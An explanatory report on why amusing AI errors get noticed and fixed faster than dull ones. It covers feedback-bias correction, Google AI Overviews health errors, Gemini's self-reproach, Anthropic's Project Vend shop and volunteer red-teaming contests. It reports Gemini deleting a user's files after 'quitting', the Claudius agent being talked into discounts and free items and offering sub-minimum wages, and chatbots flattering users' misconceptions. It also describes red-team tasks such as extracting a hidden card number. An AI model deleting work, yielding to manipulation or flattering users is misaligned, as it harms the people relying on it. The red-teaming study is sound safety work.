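A statistical correction asks nothing more of users. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose one that starts by grouping conversations by topic. A program puts requests with similar meanings together. The developer knows how much traffic each topic gets and what share of its clicks are thumbs-up, and can combine the two:

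corrected quality = (traffic share of topic 1 × positive share in topic 1) + (traffic share of topic 2 × positive share in topic 2) + …

A raw average weights each topic by its share of the clicks. If people with billing problems click ten times as often as people who want recipes, the raw average mostly reflects billing. Weighting each topic by its share of traffic instead removes this distortion.

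Correcting for differences between topics doesn't remove the distortion within a topic, because people are often more likely to click after a bad answer than after a good one. Suppose 1,000 conversations about billing produce 30 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. The chatbot may have satisfied 500 people and disappointed 500, with 6% of each group clicking. Or it may have satisfied 750, of whom 4% clicked, and disappointed 250, of whom 12% clicked. Both cases produce the same clicks, although the chatbot satisfied 50% of people in one and 75% in the other.

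To choose between them, the developer needs to know how much more readily disappointed users click. If k is their click rate divided by that of satisfied users, and q is the share of good answers, then

q / (1 − q) = k × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

The example gives a quality of 50% with k = 1 and 75% with k = 3. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore start their model with the rough assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users click and that disappointed users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. The data can then adjust both assumptions.

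They tested the correction on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers and treated a score of 7 or more as good, which made the true quality 62.5%. About half of the answers responded to requests that didn't fit any topic, so the researchers dropped them and sorted the rest into 18 topics. They then simulated the clicks and varied how much more readily disappointed users could click. The table gives each estimate's distance from the true quality in percentage points:

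| Highest possible value of k | Raw average | Reweighted by topic | Reweighted, with both starting assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

In the paper's abstract, the raw average is off by 25 to 43 points, but in the detailed results the error starts at 2.5 points. The full correction was off by 4 to 13 points. It greatly reduced the error when disappointed users were much more likely to click, but otherwise it added error by correcting for a bias that wasn't there. When the bias was strong, reweighting by topic alone left most of the error.

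The full correction is also less precise than it looks from these figures. In the main test, where k could be as high as 10, its 95% interval for the share of the chatbot's answers that were good ran from 38% to 72%. Intervals of about this width contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation, so they were at least not too narrow.

Real clicks would probably leave more uncertainty than the simulated ones. In the main simulation, users clicked in 16.7% of conversations. If Cider Chat's 200 clicks were spread evenly over 18 topics, each topic would have about 11. The starting assumption that 7% of satisfied users click also happened to match the average rate built into the simulation, and a developer can't count on guessing that accurately.

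Morandi and Viswanathan suggest deriving the assumptions from a product's past clicks. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on how good the answers were as well as on who chose to click. For this step, they propose assuming that about half of the answers were good. In the formula above, that makes k equal to thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up, so the estimated quality of the same conversations is 50% whatever the clicks were. They argue that the assumptions are loose enough to allow for a wrong guess. Even so, this correction is better suited to detecting later changes in quality than to measuring its level.

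### When an honest click is misleading

In the simulation, an answer could get a thumbs-up only if GPT-4 rated it good, and a thumbs-down only if GPT-4 rated it bad. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that they assume honest feedback, and mention spam and coordinated attacks as cases where that assumption would fail. But a user who gives a thumbs-up to a funny mistake is being honest about having enjoyed it, and the developer is wrong to count that click as evidence of a good answer.

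An invented example shows how this affects the correction. Suppose a chatbot gets equal traffic for spreadsheet help and word puzzles. Its true quality is 0.70 on spreadsheets and 0.60 on puzzles, or 0.65 overall, but people asking about spreadsheets give 90% of the clicks. In the second row of the table, amused users raise the share of positive clicks on puzzles to 0.80.

| | Positive share, spreadsheets | Positive share, puzzles | Raw average | Reweighted average | True quality |
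|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks match quality | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Amused users click thumbs-up | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Reweighting gives exactly the right answer when clicks match quality, but it increases the error from 6 points to 10 when some users are amused. Out of 1,000 clicks, 100 are about puzzles, and 20 of those are thumbs-up that would have been thumbs-down if the users hadn't been amused. Reweighting makes those 100 clicks count for half of the total instead of a tenth, so each misleading click has five times the influence.

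Whether reweighting helps depends on who clicks. If 90% of the clicks came from the puzzles instead, the raw average would be 0.79, and reweighting would reduce it to 0.75, which is closer but still 10 points too high. In either case the puzzles look better than the spreadsheets, so a team that works on its weakest topic first would wrongly start with the spreadsheets.

Users who enjoy a mistake may also not click at all. Suppose a chatbot gets 600 of 1,000 puzzles right and 400 wrong in an entertaining way. If users click thumbs-up on 6% of the right answers and thumbs-down on 1% of the wrong ones, the developer sees 36 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down. Every click is accurate, but 90% of the clicks are positive when only 60% of the answers were right.

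The formula could still recover the true figure of 60%, but only if the developer knew that k was one sixth. With the usual assumption of 2.5, it gives 96%, which is further from the truth than the raw clicks. Morandi and Viswanathan let k differ between topics, but the range they treat as plausible suits errors that annoy people, and one sixth is far below it.

False facts that users don't notice bias ratings in the same way as errors that amuse them. Flattery does too, as the high ratings of harmful Claude conversations suggest. In each case, users sincerely like an answer that deserves a lower rating. Collecting more of these clicks would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct its bias.

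Grouping by topic is also a poor way to find a charming habit that appears across topics. The groups depend on what users asked, but ChatGPT mentioned goblins in answers on all sorts of subjects. If users liked the goblins, ratings would rise in every group and no topic would stand out.

Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing the corrected estimate with a small set of conversations that people have rated directly for quality. In the invented example, a random sample of 200 puzzle conversations would give a quality estimate of about 60%, give or take 7 points, showing that the 0.80 is far too high. The raters would have to check the answers themselves, since crowdworkers missed most of the false facts in confident answers even when their job was to find errors. Checking should be easy for the puzzles, because anyone who counts the letters can see the mistake, however funny it is.

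## Google's AI Overviews: errors that were mocked and errors that were missed

Users who post screenshots of a funny mistake can draw reporters' attention to it, so funny errors might get fixed faster than dull ones. Google's AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model and shown above the ordinary search results, have contained both kinds. In May 2024 they included advice to put glue on pizza, and Google announced changes that month. They also contained misleading information about liver tests, which a charity noticed in early 2025 but Google didn't remove until January 2026.

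### Glue, rocks and rattlesnakes

Google launched AI Overviews for all American users in mid-May 2024, and people were soon posting the oddest ones. *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024) includes several posts from 19 to 21 May. One user found that typing "1000km to" and then any word reliably produced something "incredibly funny". Another reported that Google told people to do exactly what they shouldn't after a rattlesnake bite, and called such answers "genuinely dangerous".

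The most famous summary suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. It repeated, almost word for word, what seems to have been a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Another summary said that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, graduated from university in 2005. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reports that when a reporter asked about cooking spaghetti faster with gasoline, the answer was no, followed by a recipe for spicy gasoline spaghetti.

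People noticed these errors because they already knew better, and they also helped explain them. On 21 May one of them wrote that the summaries seemed to present comedy, sarcasm and satire as fact. Google gave much the same explanation in *AI Overviews*, published on 30 May. The summary about how many rocks a person should eat relied on a satirical article republished by a geological software company, because few serious web pages discuss the subject. The suggestion to use glue came from a discussion forum. In a few other cases the model had misread a page. Morris traced the claim about Jackson's degree to a university list of graduates who shared a name with a president.

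Google says it tested the summaries extensively before launch, with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on live traffic. But practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so a sample of typical queries wouldn't have included that question. The company also said that people with AI Overviews were more satisfied with their search results. That may well be true, but Google couldn't have learned of the pizza error from higher satisfaction.

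By 30 May, 11 days after the earliest posts in Morris's article, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and humour, and restricted the use of forum posts in answers that could offer misleading advice. It stopped showing summaries for some nonsensical questions and tightened the rules on when they could appear for health questions.

Google also removed individual answers. Business Insider reported that some of the stranger ones disappeared after people shared them, and that a spokesperson had confirmed the company was removing summaries for certain queries. The Inquirer's *Google tweaking AI Overview after search result gaffes* mentions an answer about Barack Obama that Google took down for violating its policies.

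### What the screenshots couldn't measure

The posts don't show how often the summaries were wrong. The BBC pointed out that nobody knew how many searches Google got right, because correct answers are less funny to share. Some of the posts were also fake. Google said it had never produced the widely shared answers about smoking while pregnant or leaving dogs in cars. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* remarked that the fakes hardly seemed to matter, since almost anything looked plausible once Google had recommended eating rocks. But fakes add work for whoever has to repair the product, because someone must check that a reported answer is real before looking for its cause.

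Google said it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Even at that rate, a hypothetical 700 million different queries could produce nearly 100 violations, enough to keep new screenshots circulating for weeks. But the policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the figure leaves out false answers that are neither.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) audited how faithfully the summaries represent their sources. One in nine claims lacked support from its source, Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. This is consistent with the figure of one in 7 million, because an unsupported claim needn't violate a policy or even be false. The glue advice would probably have passed the audit, since its source did recommend glue.

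### Health summaries that looked right

Many of the health errors came to light through specialists. In March 2025, 70 British health organisations discussed the summaries at an online meeting, and several contributed examples to the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. The forum is a membership body for people who produce health information. Four of the examples show how ordinary the mistakes looked:

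| Subject | Google's summary | The charity's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Diet with pancreatic cancer | Avoid high-fat foods | Many patients need these foods to keep up their weight, and may otherwise be unable to have treatment |
| Liver blood tests | A normal range that was accurate only for adult men | Ranges vary with sex, age and ethnicity, and some people with serious disease have normal results |
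| Multiple sclerosis (MS) | Presented primary and secondary progressive MS as successive stages | They are different diagnoses with different treatments |
| Mania | An episode lasts a week | It must last at least a week to count as mania |

A patient who had searched for any of these would have had little reason to laugh or complain, so the errors count here as unnoticed, at least by patients. Even specialists found some of them by accident. The MS Society said, in effect, that it had caught its example only by chance, and Lyme Disease Action checked Google's answer about antibiotic resistance only because an unrelated email had raised the subject.

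Some people find it especially hard to notice errors. The charity Mind found that searching for "I'm being spied on", as someone with psychosis might well do, produced advice to identify the spy and take the matter seriously. That person would probably feel the summary had confirmed their fears, as some Claude users did when the chatbot agreed that they were being persecuted.

The Patient Information Forum reported that the Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity, repeated a search and got a different answer each time, drawn from different sources. A charity checking a patient's story may therefore see a different answer from the one the patient saw. Changing answers mattered less to the people posting jokes in 2024, because "1000km to" worked with almost any word and they needed only one good screenshot.

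The British Liver Trust (2026) says it identified the liver problem in early 2025, but the summary could have been misleading people for months before then. Randall (2026) writes in *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* that the charities gave Google their evidence in May 2025. Randall directs the Patient Information Forum, but the forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* gives the date as July.

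The Guardian then investigated, working from the charities' evidence. The OECD's AI incidents monitor has an entry dated 2 January 2026, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*. Later that month, Google removed the summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests", according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. The liver summary had stayed online for roughly a year after the charity noticed it, and for six to eight months after Google received the evidence.

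Randall says that Google acted only because of the newspaper's reporting, or at least only after it. Google said that it doesn't comment on individual removals, and that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and high-quality websites supported it. This is at best a partial defence of the liver test summary. The figures were right for some readers, but the summary didn't warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, and someone reassured by it might skip a follow-up appointment.

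### Whether comedy explains the difference

| | Glue and rocks | Liver tests |
|---|---|---|
| People notice | May 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Google learns of it | Within days, from public posts | May or July 2025 |
| Newspapers and broadcasters report it | Within days | January 2026 |
| Google acts | By 30 May 2024 | January 2026 |

Comedy and plausibility probably explain much of the delay in noticing. Nobody needs training to reject glue as an ingredient, and the absurdity also makes the advice funny. A table of liver values isn't funny, and it looks plausible to anyone without the expertise to question it. Comparing the two cases therefore can't show whether the liver errors took longer to notice because they weren't funny or because readers lacked expertise. The rattlesnake advice comes closest to separating these explanations, because it was dangerous rather than funny and a user still noticed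 and posted it in the same few days. But the press reported it among the jokes, and it might not have received attention on its own.

Neither explanation accounts for the months after the charities showed Google their evidence, because experts had by then noticed the errors, taken screenshots and explained what was wrong. The liver summary had not become any funnier between the previous summer and January 2026, but Google removed it within weeks of the Guardian's first report, so publicity seems to have mattered more than humour at this stage. Funny errors attract publicity easily, while the charities needed a newspaper investigation to get it.

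The product's age may have mattered too. In May 2024 the summaries were new, reporters were looking for faults, and Google was defending the launch. A year later the summaries were a familiar part of search. The fixes also differed in how much Google would have to give up. It could stop answering questions about eating rocks without anyone missing the answers, but the charities had asked it to suspend all health summaries in the UK until it resolved the safety problems.

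The funny errors in AI Overviews came to light before the health errors, even though health questions were more common. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, while research for the Patient Information Forum found that half of people use Google to look up health information. An error is more likely to be caught when more people see it only if some of them can recognise that it is wrong.

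Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and the user has no channel for reporting it. The charities had to compile their own record, which required medical expertise and included only the errors they happened to find. In a later survey cited by the British Liver Trust, 49% of the forum's members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their own subject in the summaries. That figure is a share of organisations, so it doesn't show what share of answers were wrong.

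### Patches for famous examples

Google insisted in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, and its changes to the treatment of satire and forum posts did apply to more than pizza questions. But its most famous error, the advice to put glue on pizza, soon came back. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reports that The Verge, a technology news site, asked Google how much glue to add to pizza and got the same advice, this time with a citation to a Business Insider article about the original mistake. By 12 June, Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune could no longer get any summary by searching for pizza, cheese and glue.

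So the coverage that exposed the error had also become a source for it. The MS Society used the same mechanism to correct Google, publishing a web page that answered the question about progressive MS. The summary then gave the right answer. The charity called this approach unsustainable, since it would need to find each error and write a page about it.

Showing fewer summaries would be a more general fix, though a crude one. BrightEdge, a marketing company, estimated that the share of searches with a summary fell from 84% to 15% after the launch. If the remaining summaries were as unreliable as before, that drop would have prevented about 82% of the errors, including those nobody had noticed. Google disputed the numbers and said BrightEdge had studied an unrepresentative set of queries.

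Google's fix in January 2026 was narrow, at least at first. After it removed the two liver summaries, people could still get one by searching for "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Google said it was reviewing those as well. At the end of the month, the British Liver Trust warned that rewording the question could still produce a misleading answer. Google had described guardrails for health searches in 2024, but they did not prevent these failures.

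Letter counting shows the same difficulty in chatbots. In 2024 people enjoyed asking how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and models often answered two. Language models process text in pieces that usually contain several letters, so they don't read the spelling directly. A developer could train a model to say "three" without making it any better at other words. GPT-5 miscounted letters in "blueberry" in August 2025, so the weakness remained after about a year of jokes, but that result is too old to show how models perform in late 2026. A useful test of current models would use words that nobody has joked about and repeat each question several times, since answers can vary between attempts.

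Finding errors that look right takes a similar search by someone who knows the subject. Randall describes 25 test scenarios in which staff at The Eve Appeal posed to ChatGPT as patients with warning signs of gynaecological cancers. ChatGPT failed to identify ovarian and vulval cancer as possible causes, but a patient with the same symptoms might have found the conversation helpful.

The charities have since moved from addressing individual answers to seeking general rules. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others in asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information and monitoring of its effects on patients. Google may also face legal pressure. According to the Patient Information Forum, a German court has ruled that Google is liable for false statements in AI Overviews because they count as its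 own words.

### Gemini's self-reproach

Mockery also led Google to respond quickly and publicly when Gemini, its chatbot, began insulting itself. In June 2025 a user posted a screenshot in which Gemini had failed to fix some code and wrote "I quit." It called the code cursed and itself a fool, and said it would delete the project. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* reports that Gemini then deleted the files it had created. Cook (2025), in *Self-loathing AI*, shared the text on his blog in August because he thought it was "hilarious".

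In another user's session, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and all possible and impossible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer. The user posted the session on Reddit, and someone shared it on X, where Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI products for developers, replied on 7 August. He called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" that Google was working to fix, and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day".

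This reply came at least five weeks after the June screenshot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* lists reports throughout that period but doesn't establish when Google first knew about the fault. Windows Central reported that a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, later said it had made interim updates while it worked on a fuller solution. Amusement clearly didn't keep people from reporting this fault, but their posts can't show how many others laughed and didn't report it.

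Kilpatrick's explanation fits the 86 repetitions better than the despair that came before them, because a loop can repeat any sentence. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested whether some models are especially prone to despairing language. The researchers repeatedly rejected models' answers to tasks or questions, then scored how much frustration the replies expressed. A score of 5 or more counted as strong negative emotion.

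Gemma, Google's family of publicly downloadable models, had the highest scores. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with its 27-billion-parameter version reached a score of 5, compared with fewer than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. That version's average score rose from 1.5 after the first turn to 5.5 after the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiraled into self-criticism, but it didn't become incoherent as Gemma sometimes did.

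These scores describe what the models wrote and don't establish that a model felt anything. The researchers also deliberately pressured the models, so the percentages don't measure how often Gemini berated itself in ordinary use. But the results suggest that Google's models share a tendency that grows as a user keeps rejecting their work. Fixing only the repetition would leave that tendency in place, and users would have much less to screenshot without the 86 identical sentences.

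## What holds testers' attention: volunteer red-teamers and the shop run by Claude

Gemini's users came across its self-reproach while trying to get code fixed. Other people make chatbots fail on purpose, and many do it unpaid, for fun. If they mostly look for failures that entertain them, duller failures may go untested as well as unreported.

### Why people try to break chatbots

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 such people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions, then asked each person to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers tagged passages in nearly 27 hours of recordings and grouped the tags into themes. One of the three taggers had also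 been interviewed.

Most of the 28 interviewees (the paper uses "most" to mean at least 15) tested models simply for fun. Curiosity was another common motive, and many worried about the harm these models might do if nobody tested them openly. Some had professional reasons, and many mentioned the credit they got for posting results. One had a viral post after asking ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*.

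Enjoyment could also make up for a failure. One man asked for a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, a character from Tolkien, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. He got a story in which they sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged, and he found it "a lot more entertaining" than a fight.

Motives like these could steer people towards funny failures, but that is an inference. Inie and colleagues didn't count which errors people looked for or ignored, and the interviewees' targets also included leaked passwords, bias and false information. Several interviewees doubted that the offensive remarks that got the most press were the most harmful failures. Fun may also matter less than the sample suggests, since people who post a lot may enjoy testing more than those who rarely post.

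Most interviewees had no system for tracking their attempts, though many thought they should have one. The community mostly shared its findings as screenshots, so a failure nobody thought worth a screenshot probably left no record.

### A shop that staff enjoyed fooling

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge.

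The staff immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. One of them jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy block of metal, which started a craze. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without researching them and sold them for less than it had paid. Buying many of them caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. Staff also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

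In a video about the shop, transcribed by Learning Library, an employee describes convincing Claudius that they were Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a discount code for their followers. When a customer mentioned the code while buying something expensive, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube. Other staff then claimed to be influencers too. The joke brought in more testers, but they tested a weakness the first employee had already found.

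Claudius also made duller mistakes. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, and it charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

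Staff noticed and reported dull errors too, but Claudius failed to fix them permanently. A customer pointed out the problem with the Coke Zero, but Claudius kept selling it at that price. Another employee questioned a 25% staff discount when staff made up 99% of customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

### What play exposed and what the records showed

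For the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude and gave Claudius better tools, including a display of what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses became rare, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025).

The company also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, partly to curb the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But store credits doubled, and refunds, which give up the whole price rather than part of it, tripled. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

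So the discounting that staff had joked about improved, while a duller fault, undeserved refunds, grew. A customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain and can't see that refunds have tripled. Anthropic doesn't give the sums, so we can't tell whether the refunds cost more than the discounts had. It concedes that the shop may have made money despite its manager.

The following table separates errors that people exposed from those that Anthropic seems to have found through records. The second column is partly inference, because the company doesn't say exactly how it found each error.

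| Error | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Unjustified discounts and free items | Staff talked Claudius into them |
| A contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which US law forbids | One employee proposed it and another knew the law |
| An offer to hire an employee as a guard for less than the minimum wage | An employee reported shoplifting, and a colleague objected to the offer |
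| More refunds and store credits | Totals of transactions |
| Eight approvals of leniency for every refusal | Totals of the manager's decisions |
| Hats sold far too cheaply | Sales figures |
| All-night conversations between the agents about "eternal transcendence" | Messages that staff found in the morning |

The problem with the onion contract came to light only because an employee playfully made an odd request and somebody knew about a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. The agents' all-night conversations are among the funniest errors in the project, but no customer took part in them, so someone had to read the agents' messages to discover them.

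After many months, the staff tested the shop less. Anthropic suspected the novelty was wearing off and let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test it in their newsroom. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses in offices and newsrooms at over $1,000 and describes how users manipulated the agents.

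The slowdown suggests that testing may not last if it depends on enjoyment. But the staff may also have stopped because the easier tricks no longer worked, and Anthropic doesn't report which errors got less attention as a result.

### Which failures volunteers choose

Public contests provide some figures on what people test when they have a choice. At DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested language models in 2023. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* explains that each had 50 minutes and chose from a board of 21 tasks of varying difficulty. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the number of conversations for each task. Seven of them show the range:

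| What the contestant had to make the model do | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 |
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 |
| Claim to be human | 1,237 |
| Invent a place, such as an ocean | 1,069 |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 |
| Give false information about citizens' rights | 275 |
| Answer inconsistently by overcorrecting for a minority group | 191 |

The six most popular tasks accounted for half of the 17,469 conversations. People had almost four times as many conversations about imaginary places as about citizens' rights, although an error about voting or taxes could do more damage than one about a fictitious ocean.

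The rights task was harder than the more amusing one, so amusement alone may not explain the difference in popularity. The false information had to be able to influence what someone did, and contestants had to be able to check it on Wikipedia. A difficult task can also take several conversations, which would make it look more popular than it was. The figures don't include anyone's reasons for choosing a task.

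Results were even less balanced in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a contest to find harmless-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. In the first round, 88 people submitted 1,518 examples. They labelled 55% as sexual, 27% as showing stereotypes, 21% as violent and 2% as involving hate symbols or harassment (an image could have several labels). One participant supplied about 37% of the examples, so these shares reflect that person's interests as well as the models' weaknesses.

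The points system may have mattered too. Five trained raters judged each example, and contestants earned more points when more raters agreed that the request looked safe and the image was harmful. This scoring favoured failures that other people recognise easily, though the organisers also rewarded variety.

Contestants labelled 407 images as stereotypes, but at least three raters chose that label for only 3 images, compared with 769 for sexual imagery. Quaye and colleagues think people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that the raters were probably less diverse than the contestants. A developer who acted only on majority decisions would have discarded almost everything the volunteers found in this category, so coverage can become thin even after people have submitted reports.

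None of these contests or interviews measured whether amusement changes where testers look. To find out, researchers would have to offer tasks that were equally difficult and equally well rewarded but differed in how funny the failures were.

### The case for letting people play

Open contests attract far more testers than a company could easily hire. NIST, the US standards agency, describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

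Play can also uncover errors that aren't entertaining. The DEF CON organisers found that people can unintentionally lead a chatbot to agree with something false by sounding authoritative or just mentioning their preferences and personal details, according to the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). In one example, a model wrote about Qatar's large reserves of high-quality iron ore, though Qatar isn't a significant producer of iron.

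These are flattering errors, and they turned up in a contest about breaking safeguards. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, told ITPro Today that the finding implied that people should pay less attention to elaborate hacks and more to how chatbots confirm people's misconceptions. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* explains that a later DEF CON contest asked people to report major flaws rather than one-off tricks.

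Testers without a checklist can also react to something nobody has defined as a fault. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off did this, and so did the OpenAI researcher who asked colleagues to count goblins.

### The case for assigning the work

Organisers can get people to test dull subjects just by asking. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 American exercise with 457 participants and three mundane scenarios. People tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The paper doesn't give figures for what they found.

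Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), assigned 54 experts from nine countries to look for cultural bias while posing as ordinary users, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The scoring rewarded them for covering several categories and for finding many examples in each. They found 1,335 biased answers in half a day, and 86% of these took only one message.

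The biased answers were spread fairly evenly across gender (26%); race, ethnicity and religion (23%); geography and national identity (23%); and social or economic status (19%). The experts had chosen these categories beforehand, so the exercise shows that assignment can even out coverage within a list, but it doesn't show that the list was complete.

The list is the main weakness of this approach. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often reused existing datasets with ready-made categories of harm, and overlooked risks outside them. One focused on illegal suggestions partly because they were the most straightforward. Such a list would probably not include an excess of goblins.

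Automated testing doesn't remove the problem, because a person still has to tell the program what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much those instructions matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker then used the 45 versions against five models, and another AI judged 20,812 of the answers.

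The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). These two comparisons are less reliable than the others because the examples and definitions came with particular templates, which differed in other ways too. More detail about the target lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, but raised it for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%.

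The kind of harm testers looked for mattered nearly as much as the model they attacked. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those changes would raise it to about 20% and 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't rule out harms its instructions never mentioned.

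The experiment used no human testers and concerned harmful answers rather than verbal habits or miscounts. An automated tester keeps testing after the novelty wears off, whereas Anthropic's staff apparently lost interest. But if the person writing its instructions thinks a fault is merely funny, the program probably won't test for it. That last point is an inference, since Feffer and colleagues didn't study why people choose particular targets.

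Outsiders also have trouble checking what an exercise covered. An earlier review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), found no standard for disclosing the details, and Feffer and colleagues found that some published accounts still leave out the instructions.

### Reading conversations at random

A random sample of logs depends on neither the testers' tastes nor a list of harms. If an error occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that a sample of n conversations contains at least one is

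1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample needs 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of including an error that affects one conversation in 20, and about 3,000 for an error that affects one in 1,000. Random review can therefore catch common errors, such as Seymour Cash's generosity, with little reading, but rare errors require much more. Deliberate testing can provoke the rare ones.

Whoever reads the sample also has to recognise the error, and crowdworkers often missed false facts. Using a model makes it practical to read larger samples, but its own mistakes could outnumber the rare errors it is meant to find, as they could for the severe cases in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations.

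### Where to send a report

Testers who find a fault may not know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know such channels existed, particularly the ones run by OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

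Four of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's and Google's, accepted only vulnerabilities, a category meant mainly for security problems, so a charming error would seldom qualify. Posting a screenshot takes less effort and has a more appreciative audience. That may be one reason funny failures end up on social media, though the survey didn't test this.

Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace the separate ones. It accepts any kind of flaw, requires only six fields, and can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team fixed problems such as a missing "unknown" option.

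Someone could use the form to report a goblin, but only if they saw it as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner.
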